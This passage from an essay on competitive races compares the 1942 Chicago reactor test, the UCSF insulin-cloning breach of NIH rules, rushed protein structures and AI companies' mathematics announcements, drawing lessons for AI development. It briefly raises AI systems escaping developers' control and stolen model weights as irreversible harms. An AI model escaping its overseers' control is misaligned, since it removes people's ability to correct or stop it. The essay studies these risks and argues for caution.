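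The next morning each group rehearsed its part. Weil then pulled out the last rod in steps, some as short as six inches, and everyone waited after each one. A few neutrons are always present in uranium, and when k is below 1, each starts a chain that dies out after producing an average of 1/(1 − k) neutrons, including itself. That is 10 neutrons when k is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. So after each step the neutron count rose and then levelled off, at a height that showed how close the pile was to critical. Fermi pointed to where on the graph the pen would stop, and it stopped there. If he had been wrong, he would have found out while the reaction was still certain to die out.

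Late in the morning, the automatic safety rod slammed into the pile because the crew had set its trigger too low. Fermi sent everybody to lunch. At about half past three, the pen on the chart recorder climbed without levelling off, which showed that the reaction was sustaining itself. Fermi let it run for 28 minutes, at a power of about half a watt, before ordering the emergency rod, called Zip, back in.

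Men could control the reaction with rods and an axe only because some neutrons come out late. More than 99 percent come out the moment an atom splits, and in a graphite pile they cause the next splitting about a thousandth of a second later. That day k, the ratio of neutrons in one generation to those in the one before, reached at most 1.0006. If every neutron came out immediately, the power at that value would double in about 1,155 generations, or 1.2 seconds, and rise 400-fold in ten seconds.

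But about 0.65 percent of the neutrons come from the fragments of split atoms, on average some 13 seconds later. These delayed neutrons lengthen the average generation to about 0.08 seconds, so the power doubles in about a minute and a half. Compton, who had checked Fermi's calculations, likewise expected doubling to take "some minutes". The delay no longer protects against rapid growth once k exceeds about 1.0065, because the neutrons released immediately can then keep the reaction growing by themselves. Fermi raised k above 1 by less than a tenth of that amount.

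### What the hurry removed

In the race to be first, the project gave up a remote site and outside consent but kept its engineering safety margins. One explanation is that keeping the margins set the project back less. Weil's slow withdrawal of the control rod took less than six hours, including lunch, and locking the rods overnight delayed the work by one night. Waiting for the Argonne site would have delayed it by at least a month, or about six weeks if the crews had then needed the same two weeks to stack the bricks. If Compton had asked Hutchins for permission, he could have lost the campus site.

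The precautions also differed in whom they protected. A runaway reaction would have endangered Fermi and his colleagues and wrecked their experiment, so they had good reason to keep the rods, the axe and the cadmium solution, however much they feared the Germans. Building the reactor away from the city would mainly have protected the neighbours. The 2013 race model uses a single number for safety, so it can't represent a hurried team that keeps the precautions protecting itself and gives up those protecting other people.

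The test harmed nobody, but one good outcome is weak evidence about whether the decision was right. Groves wrote that if the pile had exploded, no one knew how far the danger would have extended. The strongest defence of Compton is that the theory was good and that Fermi checked it at every step. *CP-1 Goes Critical* quotes the official historians of the Atomic Energy Commission, who still called the decision a gamble with "a possibly catastrophic experiment".

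The time Compton saved seems to have gained the project little. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's official history, a review committee had already endorsed the next stage of the plutonium work, and on 1 December, the day before the test, Groves had told the chemical company DuPont to begin design and construction. The test's success reassured the project's leaders and may have contributed to the scientific committee's recommendation a week later to go to full-scale plutonium production without a pilot plant. In early 1943 the scientists took the pile apart and rebuilt it at Argonne, behind concrete walls five feet thick. The reactor was thus at a distance from its original neighbours within about three months, which suggests that it could have been built at a distance from the start.

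The University of Chicago built the first reactor but did not stay in control of the work that followed. It had the expertise for an experiment but lacked the industrial capacity for production reactors. The Army decided who would supply that capacity, and the Chicago scientists were disappointed to learn that a private firm would build and run the reactors.

### After Germany dropped out

When the pile went critical, Leona Woods, a graduate student who was in the squash court, thought everyone was wondering whether the Germans had already done the same. The Germans never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction. Their scientists had tested graphite that contained too much boron, which absorbs neutrons, and wrongly concluded that graphite would not work. They relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce and expensive.

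Allied investigators established late in 1944 that Germany had no bomb near completion, but the American work went on. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, had joined the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico that year because he believed that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using one. In *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985), he describes his time on the project as traumatic. He began to suspect in March 1944 that stopping Hitler might not be the project's real purpose.

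Rotblat had doubted for months that he was needed, but *Joseph Rotblat*, a biography, quotes him as saying he stayed because he "could not be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut". As long as nobody could rule out a shortcut, no amount of evidence that the Germans were behind could end the race. Rotblat resigned once he learned that the Germans had given up long before, and he left for England before Christmas.

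In *Retrospective*, an obituary in *Science*, Holdren describes Rotblat as the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would not succeed. His departure changed nothing, partly because hardly anyone heard of it. Rotblat later recounted that security officers produced a dossier accusing him of being a spy, and that the authorities forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving.

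The others may have had reasons besides habit to carry on. The United States was still at war with Japan, and a scientist could believe that a bomb would shorten that war. But the project had started because of fear of a German bomb, which was also Compton's reason for not waiting for Argonne. When that fear disappeared, the project neither stopped nor slowed down, and in August 1945 the United States used its bombs against Japan, although nobody had been racing Japan to build them.

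### Imagined rivals and real ones

In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) separate the risks of an actual race to develop AI from the risks of describing AI development as a race. They argue that either could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. In Chicago, the belief that there was a race was enough for Compton to go ahead without a remote site or consent, although Germany was nowhere near a working reactor in November 1942.

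One objection is that some races are real, and that refusing to talk about them does not make the rival go away. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh partly agree, writing that the rhetoric also reflects real changes in strategy, such as China's announced ambition to lead the world in AI. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) treats competition between the United States and China as a fact and discusses how to govern it. *The Great AI Game*, a paper from the Austrian institute oiip, denies in its subtitle that there is a race, but it still describes states and firms using many policies to keep their advantage and shut out competitors.

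The reply is also right about Compton's position. He could not have known in 1942 that the Germans had made a mistake about graphite, and if they had not, coming second might have done enormous harm. Reliable intelligence about the German programme would have helped him much more than advice to avoid the language of racing, which would have been useless. Such intelligence did change Rotblat's mind two years later.

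The Americans were wrong about how close their rival was to building the bomb, but the bomb was a real prize. AI companies can see from public tests that their rivals are a few weeks or months behind, but nobody has shown that finishing first would bring lasting power. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's warning therefore applies better today to claims about what the winner will get than to claims that competitors exist.

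The comparison has other limits. The Manhattan Project had one customer, a government at war, and by the end of 1944 a single decision in Washington could have ended the work. AI companies have many investors and customers in many countries, so no single buyer can end the race. The wartime project was also secret, which kept the public from objecting and, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's history, let Groves make decisions with little regard for normal politics. AI companies keep some models and safety tests to themselves, but people know that they exist and can argue about them. A government AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which some Americans now propose, could bring back both the single customer and the secrecy.

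Fermi could judge how close the reactor was to danger from one number, k, the neutron multiplication factor, and he had a theory that predicted each reading before he took it. The precautions that the Chicago team kept despite the race took little time because Fermi knew exactly what to measure and when to stop. AI developers have no comparable measure of how close a model is to escaping their control, and no theory that predicts where it will level off after the next step.

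## The race to clone the insulin gene, 1976 to 1978

The biologists who raced to clone the insulin gene in the late 1970s had less freedom than Arthur Compton, who chose the site of the first reactor without asking anyone likely to refuse. They had to follow written safety rules issued by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which was also a main funder of university biology.

### The rules and the racers

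Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources. They usually put it into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply and can sometimes make the protein it codes for. Isolating a gene and copying it this way is called cloning it.

Insulin was an obvious target because diabetics need it and drug companies had to extract it from dead animals. Genentech's *Cloning Insulin* reports that one pound of insulin required the glands of 23,500 animals. In the mid-1970s, experts also forecast a worldwide shortage. The forecast was wrong, but it helped to create the biotechnology industry, according to Graulich's *Invisible Frontiers*, a review of Stephen Hall's history of the race. The winners could expect scientific credit, a patent, and money from a drug company.

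Some biologists feared that bacteria given new genes might escape and spread disease. In 1974 a committee under Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues to hold off on certain experiments, and in June 1976 NIH replaced this voluntary pause with guidelines. The guidelines graded laboratories from P1, little more than an ordinary laboratory, to P4, built for the most dangerous germs. They also restricted which plasmids researchers could use. A plasmid is a small ring of DNA that carries a foreign gene into a bacterium. An advisory committee reviewed each new plasmid, and then NIH's director had to certify it.

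Three groups led the race, and each knew that the others were close. William Rutter and Howard Goodman led one at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and Walter Gilbert led another at Harvard. The third was a collaboration between City of Hope, a research hospital near Los Angeles, and Genentech, a company that the UCSF biologist Herbert Boyer had co-founded in 1976.

### The uncertified plasmid

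At the start of 1977, NIH had certified only two plasmids for work with mammalian genes, and UCSF had failed to clone insulin with one of them. Axel Ullrich, a German researcher in Goodman's laboratory, wanted to use pBR322, a better plasmid from Boyer's laboratory. NIH's advisory committee met from 15 to 17 January and approved pBR322 provisionally, pending more safety data. Boyer phoned his laboratory from Miami with the news, and a colleague there phoned Ullrich. Ullrich told Rutter that he meant to go ahead, and Rutter agreed without checking.

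Ullrich later testified that he had not known the difference between the committee's approval and the director's certification. Cook-Deegan wrote *Do Research Moratoria Work?* for a federal bioethics commission, relying heavily on Hall's book, and believes that the mistake was honest. Ullrich had been in the country for six months, and NIH's overworked staff often gave even formal decisions by telephone. Peter Seeburg, another UCSF researcher, used the same plasmid to clone the gene for rat growth hormone.

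This defence covers only the first few weeks. Ullrich and others learned at a meeting on 4 February that NIH had not certified pBR322. UCSF's biosafety committee later reported that they made no new clones after that date but kept growing and examining the ones they had. The committee found "no satisfactory explanation" for this continued work. On 1 March an NIH official told Goodman plainly that nobody could use the plasmid yet. The next day Ullrich confirmed that he had the rat insulin gene, the first gene anyone had cloned from a mammal.

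Goodman contacted the drug company Eli Lilly a week later and met Genentech's representatives three days after that. His notes from a 15 March call to Genentech read in part: "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet."

Between 16 and 19 March, Rutter telephoned DeWitt Stetten, a deputy director of NIH. Rutter testified many years later that he had meant "to convey the fact, but not to create a need to disclose". They agreed that UCSF would destroy the clones, and Ullrich reported destroying the bacteria on 19 March. NIH certified another plasmid, pMB9, on 18 April, and by UCSF's account Ullrich then used it to clone the gene again. Rutter sent the results to the journal *Science* on 9 May. At a press conference on 23 May, he and Goodman announced their success without mentioning the breach.

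Rutter and Goodman did not tell their own university's biosafety committee either. Its chairman heard rumours through a technician in May, but in June the committee still knew too little to realise that anyone had broken a rule. Unlike Compton, who could have been refused permission, Rutter and Goodman had already finished their experiment. By staying silent, they avoided an official finding that could have lost them their result.

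### What the Senate heard and what a court found

The breach became public because Nicholas Wade, a reporter for *Science*, asked NIH about it on 9 September 1977 and published an article on 30 September. By then, other scientists were asking how UCSF had worked so fast under the guidelines when Harvard was taking much longer, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977).

In November a Senate subcommittee under Adlai Stevenson III held hearings on whether the government should regulate all recombinant DNA research, including work without NIH funding. Stevenson wanted to know why UCSF had taken months to inform its biosafety committee and why NIH's officials had learned of the matter from a journalist. Rutter testified that the patent application did not rest on work with pBR322 and that no one had used pBR322 for commercial reasons. Stevenson warned the UCSF scientists that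 they would be responsible if all their colleagues had to work under new laws.

In 1995 a federal judge rejected much of Rutter's account. The University of California had sued Lilly for infringing its insulin patents, and Lilly argued that the university had obtained one of them by deceit. Lilly produced letters that Rutter and Goodman had sent each other by registered post in March 1977, which recorded a decision to destroy the bacteria but keep the purified insulin DNA. Both men testified that they had changed their minds and destroyed the DNA as well, but the judge did not believe them.

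There was also physical evidence. Cloning usually captures fragments of a gene, and a second attempt would normally yield fragments with different start and end points. But three of the four fragments in the published paper had the same start and end points as fragments that Ullrich had cloned in pBR322, and the fourth matched other data from that work. Gilbert, whose group had competed with UCSF, made this comparison as Lilly's expert, but Ullrich himself agreed that the fourth match was very unlikely to be chance.

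An appeals court reversed the finding of deceit in 1997, though it held the main claims of the patent invalid for another reason. Judge Lourie (1997), in *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company*, wrote that pBR322 "appears to have been used" but that naming the wrong plasmid didn't matter to the patent because the method worked with either. He also dismissed as speculation the trial judge's suggestion that UCSF might not have been first to apply for a patent if it had followed the rules. The reversal left the scientific evidence largely intact. It concerned what the patent office needed to know, which was separate from the university's duty to NIH.

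Judging by the dates, the breach probably saved UCSF a few weeks. Ullrich's first attempt took about six weeks, from the committee's meeting in mid-January to 2 March. If he had waited for pMB9 and worked at the same speed, he would have had the gene around 1 June, three weeks after Rutter actually submitted the paper. Harvard was still behind in the autumn, so UCSF would probably have cloned the rat gene first even if it had followed the rules, though Rutter and Goodman could not have known that in March.

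A race makes it tempting to treat approval as a formality, and UCSF's researchers did so. The advisory committee met four times a year, while researchers near the end of a cloning attempt worked around the clock. Once the experts had said the plasmid was acceptable, the director's signature must have seemed like paperwork. Rutter and Goodman also thought the danger was "hypothetical", as they put it in their letters, so competition is only part of the explanation. But they could have thought the rule pointless and still waited for the signature. The race gave UCSF's researchers a reason not to wait, and after 4 February they also had a result they did not want to lose.

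### Harvard's month at Porton Down

Gilbert's group lost time to local rules as well as federal ones. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), banned recombinant DNA research until a citizens' committee had examined the risks, and lifted the ban only in early 1977. Harvard then had no finished P3 laboratory. The Harvard Crimson's *A Scientific Race* (November 1978) reported that Gilbert had been using MIT's P3 laboratory for the previous year.

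The group nevertheless got bacteria to make rat proinsulin, from which the body makes insulin. *A bacterial clone synthesizing proinsulin* (Villa-Komaroff, Efstratiadis and colleagues, 1978) describes how the group joined the rat gene to a bacterial one, so that the bacteria produced a protein that was part insulin. They used the plasmid pBR322, which NIH had certified in July 1977. Harvard had used the same plasmid as UCSF, but legally and more than a year later.

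Human insulin was harder to pursue because the guidelines were stricter for DNA from humans and their close relatives, which seemed more likely to carry viruses that could infect people. Gilbert now needed a P4 laboratory, and he found one at Porton Down, Britain's germ warfare establishment. In the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA*, he recalls flying over with his students and "a laboratory in a kit". Everyone changed all their clothes and showered on the way in and out, and there were gas masks in case an alarm forced them to sterilise the whole laboratory. *Sorry, It Sort of Leaked* (Chira, 1978) instead attributes the trip to Britain's less strict regulations. Both reasons may be true, since a British P4 laboratory was useful only if British rules allowed the experiment.

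The group worked for a month and failed. They had taken RNA, the working copy of a gene, from a human tumour that produced insulin, and made DNA from it. They then searched this DNA for the insulin gene using a piece of the rat gene as a tag, as Gilbert explains in the DNA Learning Center's *Cloning the human insulin gene*. The two genes are so alike that one sticks to the other. But while the group was preparing for the trip, a speck of dried rat DNA on a glass tube or plate had mixed with the human material. The tag would stick to rat DNA at least as well as to human DNA, so the test could not reveal the contamination. When they sequenced the gene they had cloned, they found it was the rat's.

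Dirty glassware could have ruined the same experiment at Harvard, and the gas masks and showers did not cause the mistake. But the rules made it take much longer to fix. The group could have washed the glassware and started again within days at Harvard, but a second attempt in England had to wait until January. Harvard's biohazards officer told its researchers to clean their glassware with acid from then on.

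### Genentech's synthetic gene

The City of Hope and Genentech team built its insulin genes from chemicals, so it did not need DNA from a human or a rat. Chemists already knew the order of the amino acids in insulin's two chains, one of 21 and the other of 30. Three letters of DNA code for each amino acid, so 153 letters are enough for both chains. Keiichi Itakura's group at City of Hope worked out suitable sequences and made the DNA.

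The team put the gene for each chain into a separate strain of bacteria, attached to the gene for a large bacterial protein. Between the two genes they placed the code for methionine, an amino acid that human insulin does not contain, so a chemical that cuts proteins at methionine released the insulin chain undamaged. They then purified the two chains and joined them. They detected human insulin on 24 August 1978, the same month that Gilbert's group found it had cloned the rat gene again. Genentech announced the result on 6 September. Riggs (2006) names Itakura, Arthur Riggs, David Goeddel and Roberto Crea as members of the team in the oral history *City of Hope's Contribution to Early Genentech Research*.

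For two reasons, this work fell outside the rules that slowed the universities. The strictest requirements applied to DNA taken from mammals, and Itakura made his DNA from chemicals. The guidelines also applied to institutions that took NIH money, and Genentech was paying for this work itself. NIH had turned down an application to synthesise the gene for somatostatin, a smaller hormone, before Genentech funded that project as a trial run for insulin. Boyer's laboratory at UCSF did part of the somatostatin work without filing the usual agreement with NIH, on the grounds that a company had paid.

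The rules therefore helped decide which technical route won. How much is uncertain, because synthesis had its own advantages. Insulin is a short protein, and chemists had just found a much faster way to make DNA. Harvard might also have lost under identical rules, because its glassware was contaminated. The blogger Trevor Klee argues that regulation hampered university laboratories, which is plausible. He also argues that it scared large companies away from the project, but Lilly was already meeting UCSF's scientists in March 1977, so it was at least willing to buy the results.

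Treating synthetic DNA more leniently could be justified on safety grounds, because DNA from a tumour might carry an unknown virus, whereas a synthetic gene contains only the sequence that the chemists chose. A rule that pushes competitors towards the better understood method may do some good even if it slows nobody down. But bacteria that carry the insulin gene pose the same risk whether taxpayers or investors fund the work, so there is no similar argument for exempting a laboratory because of its funding.

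Gilbert kept trying to make human insulin in useful quantities, but Genentech's insulin went to market. In the DNA Learning Center's *Close but no cigar*, he says his project reached 19 of the 20 milligrams per litre it needed to be commercially useful.

### The power of the purse

Universities obeyed the guidelines mainly because NIH could withdraw their grants, since the guidelines were not law. Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School had served on the committee that drafted them, but he publicly called the dangers "imaginary". After an environmental group discovered that NIH had no formal agreement on file for his experiments, NIH suspended his recombinant DNA grants for five months while it investigated, and then cleared him. Members of his laboratory said that he had always followed the containment rules.

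NIH took no further action against UCSF, so the group kept its funding and its priority despite having broken a safety rule. Another scientist lost five months of funding without having broken one. NIH was harsher with Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, who put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad in 1980 without his university's permission. After investigations that lasted until May 1981, it ended several of his grants. The threat of losing funding was real, but NIH used it unevenly and could punish only the violations it discovered.

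Biologists had observed the voluntary pause of 1974 even though breaking it would not have put their funding at risk, and Cook-Deegan knows of no violations. This is encouraging evidence for self-restraint, but the pause came before the insulin race was properly under way, when breaking it would have brought a smaller reward.

A government could enforce a safety rule on a university that trained an advanced AI model with public grants by threatening to withdraw the money. OpenAI and Anthropic don't depend on such grants, so a rule for them would need some other penalty. In 1977, senators noticed the same gap in the NIH guidelines, which did not bind privately funded companies, but Congress never passed a law to close it.

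### Whether the rules were too strict

Nobody is known to have been harmed by the UCSF experiments. In May 1977 researchers at the University of Washington reported data showing that the forbidden plasmid, pBR322, was among the safest systems available when used in weakened bacteria. Ullrich had meanwhile switched to pMB9, which was more cumbersome and less safe, so obeying the rule slightly increased whatever danger there was.

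Many scientists came to regret the exercise. Berg, who had led the call for a pause, told a senator that it had become "nightmarish and disastrous", according to Distillations, the magazine of the Science History Institute. *Early Recombinant Protein Therapeutics* records that NIH later relaxed the guidelines as researchers grew familiar with the technology. Cook-Deegan concludes that the feared hazards never proved substantial and that rigid legislation would have been a serious error.

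These judgments rest on evidence that nobody had in 1976. NIH's committee asked for safety data on pBR322 because none existed, and NIH certified it less than two months after the data arrived. That was a short delay for a new technology with unknown risks, though it felt long to people racing to clone a gene. A better criticism is that the guidelines gave regulators no quick way to act on favorable data. If NIH could have certified pBR322 within days of its committee's meeting, UCSF would have had little to hide.

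UCSF's silence may also have helped preserve the flexibility that scientists later praised. In the spring of 1977, Congress was considering bills to make the rules permanent and stricter, and NIH's director was trying to keep most oversight inside the universities. Cook-Deegan thinks that news of the breach then might have wrecked the director's strategy and led to a harsher law. By the time Wade's article appeared, researchers had cloned useful genes, and more scientists believed that the risk of an accident was low.

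## Racing for scientific credit: protein structures and AI mathematics

The biologists who raced to clone the insulin gene wanted a patent and a drug company's money as well as scientific credit, so their case can't show how the wish for credit affects scientists on its own. Most university research leads to no patent or product. If university scientists still rush to be first, then moving the development of advanced AI from companies to universities wouldn't end the race, because researchers would compete for credit instead of profit.

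### Credit as property

Robert Merton, a sociologist at Columbia University, gave the classic account of scientific credit in a 1957 paper on priority. A scientist who publishes a discovery gives up control of it, because anyone may then use it. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) quote Merton's line that the only remaining property right is "the recognition by others" of the scientist's part in the result. Garfield also credits Merton, in *Ownership Rights in Science*, with showing that peer recognition is central to how science rewards people.

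Recognition brings jobs, grants and prizes, so it can motivate research that nobody could sell. It also gives scientists a reason to publish what they find. But the credit goes mainly to whoever publishes first, and someone else may publish first while a scientist is still checking a result. Charles Darwin complained that the custom of naming a species after its first discoverer put "a premium on hasty and careless work". Yet he was distraught when Alfred Wallace sent him a manuscript that closely resembled his own unpublished theory of evolution.

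### Important proteins and rushed structures

In most fields, it is hard to tell whether a poor result comes from haste or from a difficult question, but it is easier in structural biology. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, usually by growing protein crystals and firing X-rays at them. Journals require them to deposit each structure in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores all structures on the same scales. The scores measure how much detail the X-rays picked out, how well the model fits the data, and how much of the protein is bent at improbable angles.

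The economists Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, combined these scores into one quality index and applied it to 20,434 structures deposited up to 2018, each the first for its protein. They also estimated how important each protein would have looked before the work began. To do this, they predicted how often other scientists would cite the paper reporting the structure, using only facts a biologist could have known at that point, such as whether the protein was human and how many papers already discussed it.

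Important proteins attracted more competition. About 6 percent of structures at the 10th percentile of predicted importance were in a race, meaning that separate teams were finishing the same structure at the same time. At the 90th percentile, the share was nearly 4 percentage points higher. Structures at the 90th percentile were also finished about two and a half months sooner, and their quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower. When Hill and Stein compared structures from the same laboratory, the important ones were still worse by about 0.5 standard deviations, so a preference for famous proteins among careless scientists isn't the main explanation for the lower quality.

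A more serious objection is that important proteins may be harder to work on. Adjusting for protein size, a good guide to difficulty, shrank the gap by only a tenth. Hill and Stein then compared ordinary university and company laboratories with structural genomics groups. These publicly funded teams aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible, and they publish papers on few of their structures.

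| | University and company laboratories | Structural genomics groups |
|---|---|---|
| Structures in the sample | 16,215 | 4,219 |
| Share with a published paper | 83% | 19% |
| Average time from X-ray data to deposit | 1.7 years | 0.6 years |
| Extra time spent on important proteins | −2.5 months | +1.8 months |
| Difference in quality on important proteins (standard deviations) | −0.65 | −0.26 |

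Structural genomics groups and laboratories that cared about priority did equally good work on unimportant proteins. On important ones, the laboratories that cared about priority did worse by about 0.4 standard deviations, which Hill and Stein attribute to competition. The remaining 0.26 could reflect real difficulty, or the structural genomics groups may have felt some competition too. The estimate of 0.4 is right only if importance is equally correlated with hidden difficulty in both groups, which nobody can check directly.

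The structural genomics groups were also more than a year faster overall, mainly because they seldom stopped to write a paper, and their speed did not make their work bad. They took longer over more important proteins than over less important ones, while the competing laboratories did the opposite.

Structures that were actually in a race were only 0.02 standard deviations worse than the others, which is not statistically significant. This fits less well with the idea that competition lowers quality. Hill and Stein reply that biologists respond to the rivals they fear, whom they usually can't see, so the races recorded in the archive are a poor measure of competitive pressure. They instead used whether a protein was human as their measure, since medical uses attract competitors. By this method, the extra competition for human proteins sped up work on structures by about two months and made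 them 0.2 standard deviations worse. But taken literally, the same calculation implies that going from no chance of a race to a certain one would lower quality by seven standard deviations. Hill and Stein call that an extreme comparison, outside the variation in their data. The size of the figure may also be a sign that human proteins differ in some other way that affects quality.

In their survey experiment, they asked structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. They told some that a rival was almost certainly working on the same thing and others that this was unlikely. Among the 309 who answered, those with a likely rival expected to spend 11 months finishing the project, compared with 17 months for the others. They also planned slightly fewer checks. Their score on an index of six steps, from repeating key experiments to proofreading, was 3.4 percent lower,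 and the difference was between 5 and 10 percent for the experiments themselves. Only about a tenth of the biologists invited replied, and people may overstate their own care. But similar questions put to more than 8,000 scientists, most of them in other fields, produced the same pattern almost everywhere.

### The price of a poor structure

A rough structure is often good enough for working out what a protein does, but drug designers need a better one. About 35 percent of the structures from competing laboratories miss the usual resolution threshold. Hill and Stein estimate that the best versions from later teams close three-quarters of the gap in quality between the structures these laboratories first produced and those they would have produced without competition.

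The repair is slow and expensive because it normally requires a new crystal and a new experiment, and someone other than the biologists who skimped usually pays for it. The first improvement arrives after 3.1 years on average. Hill and Stein put the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion, depending on what a structure costs and which repeats count as repairs. The upper figure is too high, since it includes every repeated structure, even those that improved nothing. The lower figure is still more than the roughly $1 billion the United States spent on its main structural genomics programme.

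These results weaken the case that universities would be naturally careful builders of advanced AI. University scientists with nothing to sell were among those who rushed. Structural genomics groups, which rushed less, had a different mission and funders who did not expect a paper for every structure. This suggests that the terms of funding matter more than the kind of institution. These groups also generally worked on less contested proteins, so they are weaker evidence of how a mission-driven group would behave with a determined rival close behind.

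### What the loser forfeits

In *Scooped!*, Hill and Stein used the same archive to measure how much a team loses by coming second. The archive keeps a structure hidden for some months after a team deposits it, usually until a journal publishes the paper. Hill and Stein found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which teams deposited the same protein before they could see each other's work. The losing teams had already finished their research, so they lost only the reward for being first.

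The loss was moderate. The losing paper received 21 percent fewer citations than the winning paper, so the winner got only 56 percent of the two papers' citations. The losing paper was also almost 20 percent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. Scientists on the losing team received 20 percent fewer citations to their later work, and the newcomers among them received 34 percent fewer.

Reputation could matter more than being first. When an obscure laboratory beat a well-known one, the well-known laboratory still got 54 percent of the citations. When the well-known laboratory won, it got 65 percent.

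Hill and Stein asked biologists to imagine that they had just completed a very promising project. On average, the biologists put the chance that a rival would publish first at 27 percent, and expected to receive 59 percent fewer citations than the winner if that happened. In the most similar real races, the chance was about 8 percent and the citation gap about 14 percent. The biologists may have been thinking of broader kinds of overlap than the archive records, which could explain part of the difference. If the rest is real, scientists hurry partly because they overestimate the threat from rivals, and accurate information would slow them down without harming anyone.

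As another remedy, some journals now offer a grace period during which they will still consider a scientist's paper after a rival has published the same finding. Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2021), in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*, tested the idea in a computer model in which successful research habits spread. In the model, rewarding priority led scientists towards smaller and less reliable studies, and a larger reward for coming second reduced the harm. Faster journals could increase the harm, because they make it easier to benefit from quick work. The grace period resembles the lottery in Gan's model of AI labs, which awards the prize regardless of who arrives first, but such a rule is much easier to arrange for journal articles than for a market worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

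A protein has one correct structure, and there is some value in a second experiment that confirms it. Hill and Stein suggest that losing a race might be worse in a theoretical subject such as pure mathematics, because a second proof of a theorem adds less. AI companies have recently been racing each other in pure mathematics.

### Two days at the Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of that year's problems, scoring 35 points, enough for a gold medal. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later.

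OpenAI had three former medallists mark its answers and published the proofs, while the Olympiad's own coordinators marked Google DeepMind's answers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company had waited to announce its result because the Olympiad's board had asked AI companies to hold off until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received the recognition they deserved. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that his team had been in touch with one organiser, who had asked only that they wait until after the closing ceremony, and that the team had done so. Harmonic, a smaller company, said that the board had asked it to wait until 28 July.

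These accounts can all be true if the organisers told different companies different things. OpenAI gained two days of attention by forgoing official grading, and as far as anyone knows its score was right. The students had the most to lose from an early announcement and could not prevent one.

### The rumour about Navier–Stokes

In September 2026, a more bitter dispute broke out over a bigger prize, a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Engineers use these equations every day, but nobody had proved whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down, with speeds that grow without limit. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for the answer.

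Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, were getting close to finding such a breakdown with the help of AI tools, including OpenAI's. On 1 September, OpenAI heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes the company as saying it was "inspired by these rumors" and by a jump in the ability of an unreleased model. OpenAI set the model to work on all the open Millennium problems. About 10,000 copies, working together as agents, spent 88 hours on Navier–Stokes. NPR estimates that this work would cost $6 million to $10 million at OpenAI's public prices.

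The rumour was wrong. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that OpenAI finished on 6 September and then approached Buckmaster and Alpöge to propose a joint announcement. It learned only then that they had solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction. OpenAI had hurried to catch up with rivals who had not yet finished. These rivals were close, however, unlike the German reactor project that Compton feared. Mathematicians widely expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium problem solved.

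On 8 September, OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes result on a call with reporters. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* that nobody outside the company had yet seen the proof, while Buckmaster and Alpöge had already published versions of their work that a computer could check. Buckmaster then said publicly that OpenAI had offered to make him an author of its paper if he dropped Alpöge, who worked for a competitor.

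He also suspects that OpenAI, or its agents, knew more about the pair's approach than the company has admitted. OpenAI denies that it used their prompts or proofs. The newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, reports that the company at first could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. No evidence shows that their drafts trained the model that found the proof. In an ordinary priority dispute both sides can produce their notebooks, but here outsiders cannot settle the question because only OpenAI can inspect the training data.

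The proof appears to be right. OpenAI had another AI model spend 17 hours translating it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. The Lean version passed, and by 22 September mathematicians generally accepted the result. At the time of the announcement, IBTimes Australia noted that the Clay Institute had not accepted it. OpenAI has said it won't claim the $1 million prize.

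The explanation suffered. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the 166-page manuscript. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that the paper doesn't distinguish the important parts from the routine ones. Buckmaster felt forced to release his own preliminary results early, and he admits that they aren't well written either. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a statement complaining of "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians.

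Because of the haste, the proof was checked but not written in a form that people can learn from. Checking it took less than a day of machine time and protected OpenAI from the embarrassment of a false claim. Writing a more instructive proof would have taken much longer and mainly benefited other mathematicians. As at Chicago in 1942, the people in the race kept the precaution that took little effort and protected them.

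OpenAI responded by setting up an advisory group of mathematicians to help review and publish its results. The group may improve how OpenAI reports discoveries, but OpenAI said the group would not advise it on how to pace its internal progress in mathematics.

### From hasty claims to hasty systems

Other people can correct a hasty scientific claim. A biologist can solve the protein again, an official grader can mark the Olympiad answers, and a mathematician can rewrite the proof. The correction may take years and cost billions across a field, as it did in structural biology, but the mistake itself does nothing to prevent correction or to spread. An AI system built in haste, however, could do damage that nobody can reverse. A company cannot recall a model's weights once a thief has copied them, and it might not be able to regain control of a system that has escaped.

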